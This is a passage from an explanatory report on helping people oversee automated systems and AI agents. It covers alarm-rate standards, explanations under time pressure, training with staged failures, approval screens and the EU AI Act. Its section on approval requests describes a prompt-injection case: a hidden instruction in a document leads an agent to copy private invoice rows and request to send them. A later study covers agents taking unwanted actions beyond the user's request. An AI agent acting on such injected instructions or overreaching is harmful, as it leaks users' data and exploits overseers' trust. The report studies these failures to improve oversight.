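People don't always make good use of a machine's confidence. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot-counting task, participants did no better with a confidence figure than without one. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers got better results in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, where 132 people sorted the objects in distorted photographs into 16 categories. Next to the photograph, an AI shaded each category green, using darker shades for higher confidence. People improved with all three versions of the AI, including one that was worse at the task than they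 were, and they often overruled it correctly.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that this happened because people are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to rate their own confidence, and learned the right answer after every photograph. Such immediate feedback is rare at work, where the right answer may emerge months later or never. The experiment had no time limit. It also had no group that saw the AI's answers without the shading, so it can't show how much the shading contributed.

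### Limits on the number of alarms

Grading doesn't help much if a hundred alarms arrive together. In process industries such as oil refining, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 give targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. These are the usual figures from ISA-18.2.

| Measure, per operator | Very likely acceptable | Most that is manageable |
|---|---|---|
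| Alarms per day | About 150 | About 300 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | About 1 | About 2 |

The standard also recommends that alarm floods, commonly defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, occur in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods. An operator has five minutes for each alarm when two arrive in ten minutes, but only one minute when ten arrive. The security operations centre described earlier received 24,000 alerts on its quietest day, 160 times the daily target, although several analysts may have shared them.

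ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so engineers can meet the alarm-rate targets partly by removing alarms that require no action. They can also group alarms that share a cause. These changes take none of the operator's time during an emergency, but engineers have to predict which signals will matter. The daily average can be low even when there are dangerous periods, so the separate limit on alarm floods matters more for people with seconds to act.

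### Showing the evidence behind the output

Operators can check a machine's output only if they can see evidence for or against it. In the air traffic experiment Wickens describes, the normal radar display showed the aircraft from above, so controllers couldn't easily see whether a climb the aid recommended would take one aircraft into another. Half of the participants also had the side view mentioned earlier, which showed the aircraft's heights.

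The side view reduced the harm from the aid's first failure and helped a little when the aid was right. Participants who had it also knew more about the state of the airspace. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch" because the display reduced that harm without losing the aid's benefits. It probably worked so well because it showed the one dimension people needed to judge the advice. A large altitude display might have done the same on the Vincennes.

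Operators can't always use extra information quickly, and in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment the display with more information didn't offset the effect of time pressure. A designer who expects operators to have only seconds should therefore work out which single fact would most often expose an error and put it next to the output.

### Explanations under pressure

An explanation saves time only if checking it is quicker than doing the task. An operator can check a classifier's explanation that an aircraft is sending a military code by looking at one field on the screen, but checking an explanation that the aircraft is behaving like an attacker means judging the whole track again.

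In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested how explanations work under pressure. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it, and a third read a justification written by ChatGPT.

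Every participant worked under three payment schemes. The ordinary one paid 50 cents for each right answer. Another added a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong answer, and a third paid the 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds. The table compares the two pressured schemes with the ordinary one. "Using right advice" means correcting a mistake after the AI gave the right answer, and "resisting wrong advice" means keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong.

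| Explanation | With a penalty for errors | With a 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change in using right advice, worse at resisting wrong advice | Little change in using right advice, worse at resisting wrong advice |
| Highlighted words | Better at using right advice, no change in resisting wrong advice | Worse at both |
| Written justification | Worse at both | Worse at both |

Without pressure, the written justifications improved people's use of advice, but either a time limit or the threat of a penalty cancelled the benefit. Highlighting made people worse at using correct advice without pressure, and the threat of a penalty partly reversed this. Many of these differences are small, and in the statistical analysis neither pressure nor the type of explanation reliably predicted how well people used correct advice. The type of explanation did predict how well they resisted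 wrong advice, and pressure predicted overall accuracy, which fell slightly under the time limit.

With either kind of explanation, hurried people used less of the AI's right advice, so they may have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, but greater reliance alone would have led them to use more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. The hurried people also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 of their 30 seconds.

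The experiment made it hard for explanations to help. People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. ChatGPT justified whichever verdict it was given and could have justified the opposite one, so its explanations took time to read but couldn't show whether the verdict was right.

In the alien task, the AI explained its suggestion by naming an intermediate symptom, which participants could check against the rules. With a timer, people who saw the suggestion and its reason first scored much higher than people working alone and took no longer. Nobody received the suggestion without the reason, so the reason may have contributed little to the higher scores. Still, the result shows that people can fit a short, checkable explanation into limited time.

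### Telling people about errors and letting them practise

A briefing takes no time during the task. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared three briefings for people choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard. One gave general information, one explained that the system could make errors, and one emphasised that the participant was responsible for the decision. Participants who were told about possible errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising responsibility unexpectedly did not have this effect.

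One possible reason is that a warning about errors gives people something to look for, while a reminder of responsibility only worries them. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though careful people might do both anyway. The briefing worked by increasing checking, so it may do little for someone who has no time to check. Knowing about possible errors doesn't always protect people either, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of AI training.

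Practice with staged failures goes further, because people experience the machine being wrong. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Seeing the aid fail during training made people check its later diagnoses more, although they still didn't check everything they needed to. Drivers who have taken over from an automated car once are about a second faster the next time.

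This kind of training suits jobs where people have only seconds, since all the learning happens beforehand. Trainers need to be careful about how often the machine fails, though, because if it fails in half of the exercises and almost never at work, operators may learn to reject correct output. The exercises should also include varied failures, so that crews don't learn to spot only one kind.

### Slowing the process and choosing a safe default

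Designers can sometimes give people more time to decide. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's answer. In an office, designers can usually make an AI agent wait for a person's decision. On a ship under missile attack, they can help the crew detect the missile earlier or give them fewer other tasks.

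If the person may not answer in time, the designer also has to decide what the machine does without an answer. A car on a motorway can slow down and stop, and an agent that is about to send an email can leave it unsent. These defaults are safe because a delay does much less harm than a wrong action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and for a warship both firing and holding fire can be disastrous. If no default is safe, a time limit on the operator's answer only moves the decision to whoever programmed the default.

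*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a related default for AI agents, with no people involved. Software tracked where each file's contents had come from and blocked an action if it broke the user's rules or if the record was too incomplete to tell. With one agent, this reduced the share of attempts that ended in a harmful action from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The results show that refusing when in doubt can work, but the test didn't cover doubt that arises because a person hasn't answered.

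### Better approval requests for AI agents

The same researchers also studied requests that do reach a person. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the user knows what is in the file, because the recipient and the action are both allowed.

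Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
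| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Compared with a bare description, the two fullest screens at best more than halved the share of harmful but safe-looking requests that people approved, but they roughly doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be chance, although people were faster with the linked version. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

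A display that shows what an approval will do could also help with mode confusion. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to be ready in 2003 might not have given the order if the screen had shown that it would fire an interceptor.

Careful decisions that take 33 seconds each are practical only if there are few of them. Five requests a day would take less than three minutes, while 500 would take about four and a half hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar case with a mathematical model in which each request tires the reviewer. In the model, asking about more actions lets more dangerous ones through past a certain point. The data about risky actions were real, but the effect of fatigue was assumed rather than measured.

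Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action themselves. Others had an AI reviewer that allowed routine actions and passed the rest to them. The remaining participants set their own standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

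| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set standing rules had fewer requests to answer but blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already handled the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

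Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's coding study, people refused the planted command much less often after 50 requests. Yan's result therefore shows that people can approve too much without being tired, but it doesn't refute the argument about fatigue. The most promising design would send people few requests and show the consequences of each, but none of these studies tested the two together over a long working day.

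*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a broader approach, graduated autonomy, in which the operator chooses a form of oversight that suits the task's length and stakes. People might review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent midway, while the agent flags uncertainty and irreversible steps. Data from Anthropic suggest that experienced users already work somewhat like this. They let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

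### Proposals for keeping supervisors alert

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help people supervise agents and recommend using several together, but they don't test any of them. Other work provides evidence for some of them, and the table gives the closest evidence.

| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Have people record their own view first | Several experiments, with conflicting results |
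| Set limits on what an agent may do without approval | Yan's standing rules blocked less than approving each action |
| Check actions automatically before a person sees them | Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands |
| Teach people what errors to expect | More checking in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues |
| Plant known errors to see whether people catch them | Anthropic did this to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
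| Review related actions as a batch | No trial with agents reported |
| Breaks, rotation, shifts and regular work without AI | No trial with agents reported |
| Reviewers who don't benefit from approving | No trial with agents reported |

Planted errors would reveal a tired reviewer before a real mistake got through, and a manager could then offer a break or move the reviewer to other work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who knew about the measure might just wait longer before clicking.

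Even without a trial to support them, breaks and rotation have a practical advantage because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. They don't help someone who is rested but has five seconds to decide.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used in hiring, border control and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

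For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. The rule resembles Berger and colleagues' proposal, but it doesn't require the two people to judge before they see the machine's answer, so the same wrong match could influence both.

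The article sets no minimum decision time and no test of whether overseers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can meet these demands at each decision. A company might try to comply by warning staff about automation bias and giving them an override button. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment suggests that the warning should describe the system's possible errors. The studies of approval requests suggest that a button achieves little if people can't see what they are approving.

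The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the radar operator's classifier.

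### Choosing a remedy

The table lists each remedy with the misreading it is most likely to reduce and the time people need to use it. When people have only seconds to use a remedy, designers or trainers usually have to prepare it in advance.

| Remedy | Misreading it addresses | Time available to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe automatic default | Any misreading that leaves the person undecided | Seconds or none, if a safe state exists |
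| Training with staged failures | Believing wrong output, or not noticing that the machine has failed | Seconds |
| Graded alarm or well-calibrated confidence | Believing a false signal or dismissing a true one | Seconds |
| Fewer alarms, grouped by cause | Missing a true alarm among many | Seconds to minutes |
| One key piece of evidence beside the output | Believing a false signal, or attaching a true one to the wrong object | Seconds |
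| Statement of what an approval will do | Misjudging what the machine is about to do | About half a minute |
| Explanation that people can check quickly | Believing wrong output | About half a minute or more |
| Person judges first | Letting wrong output shape how they see the evidence | About a minute or more |
| Second independent judge | Believing a false signal or dismissing a true one | Minutes, or less if both judge at once |
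| Briefing on the system's known errors | Accepting wrong output without checking | Enough time to check |
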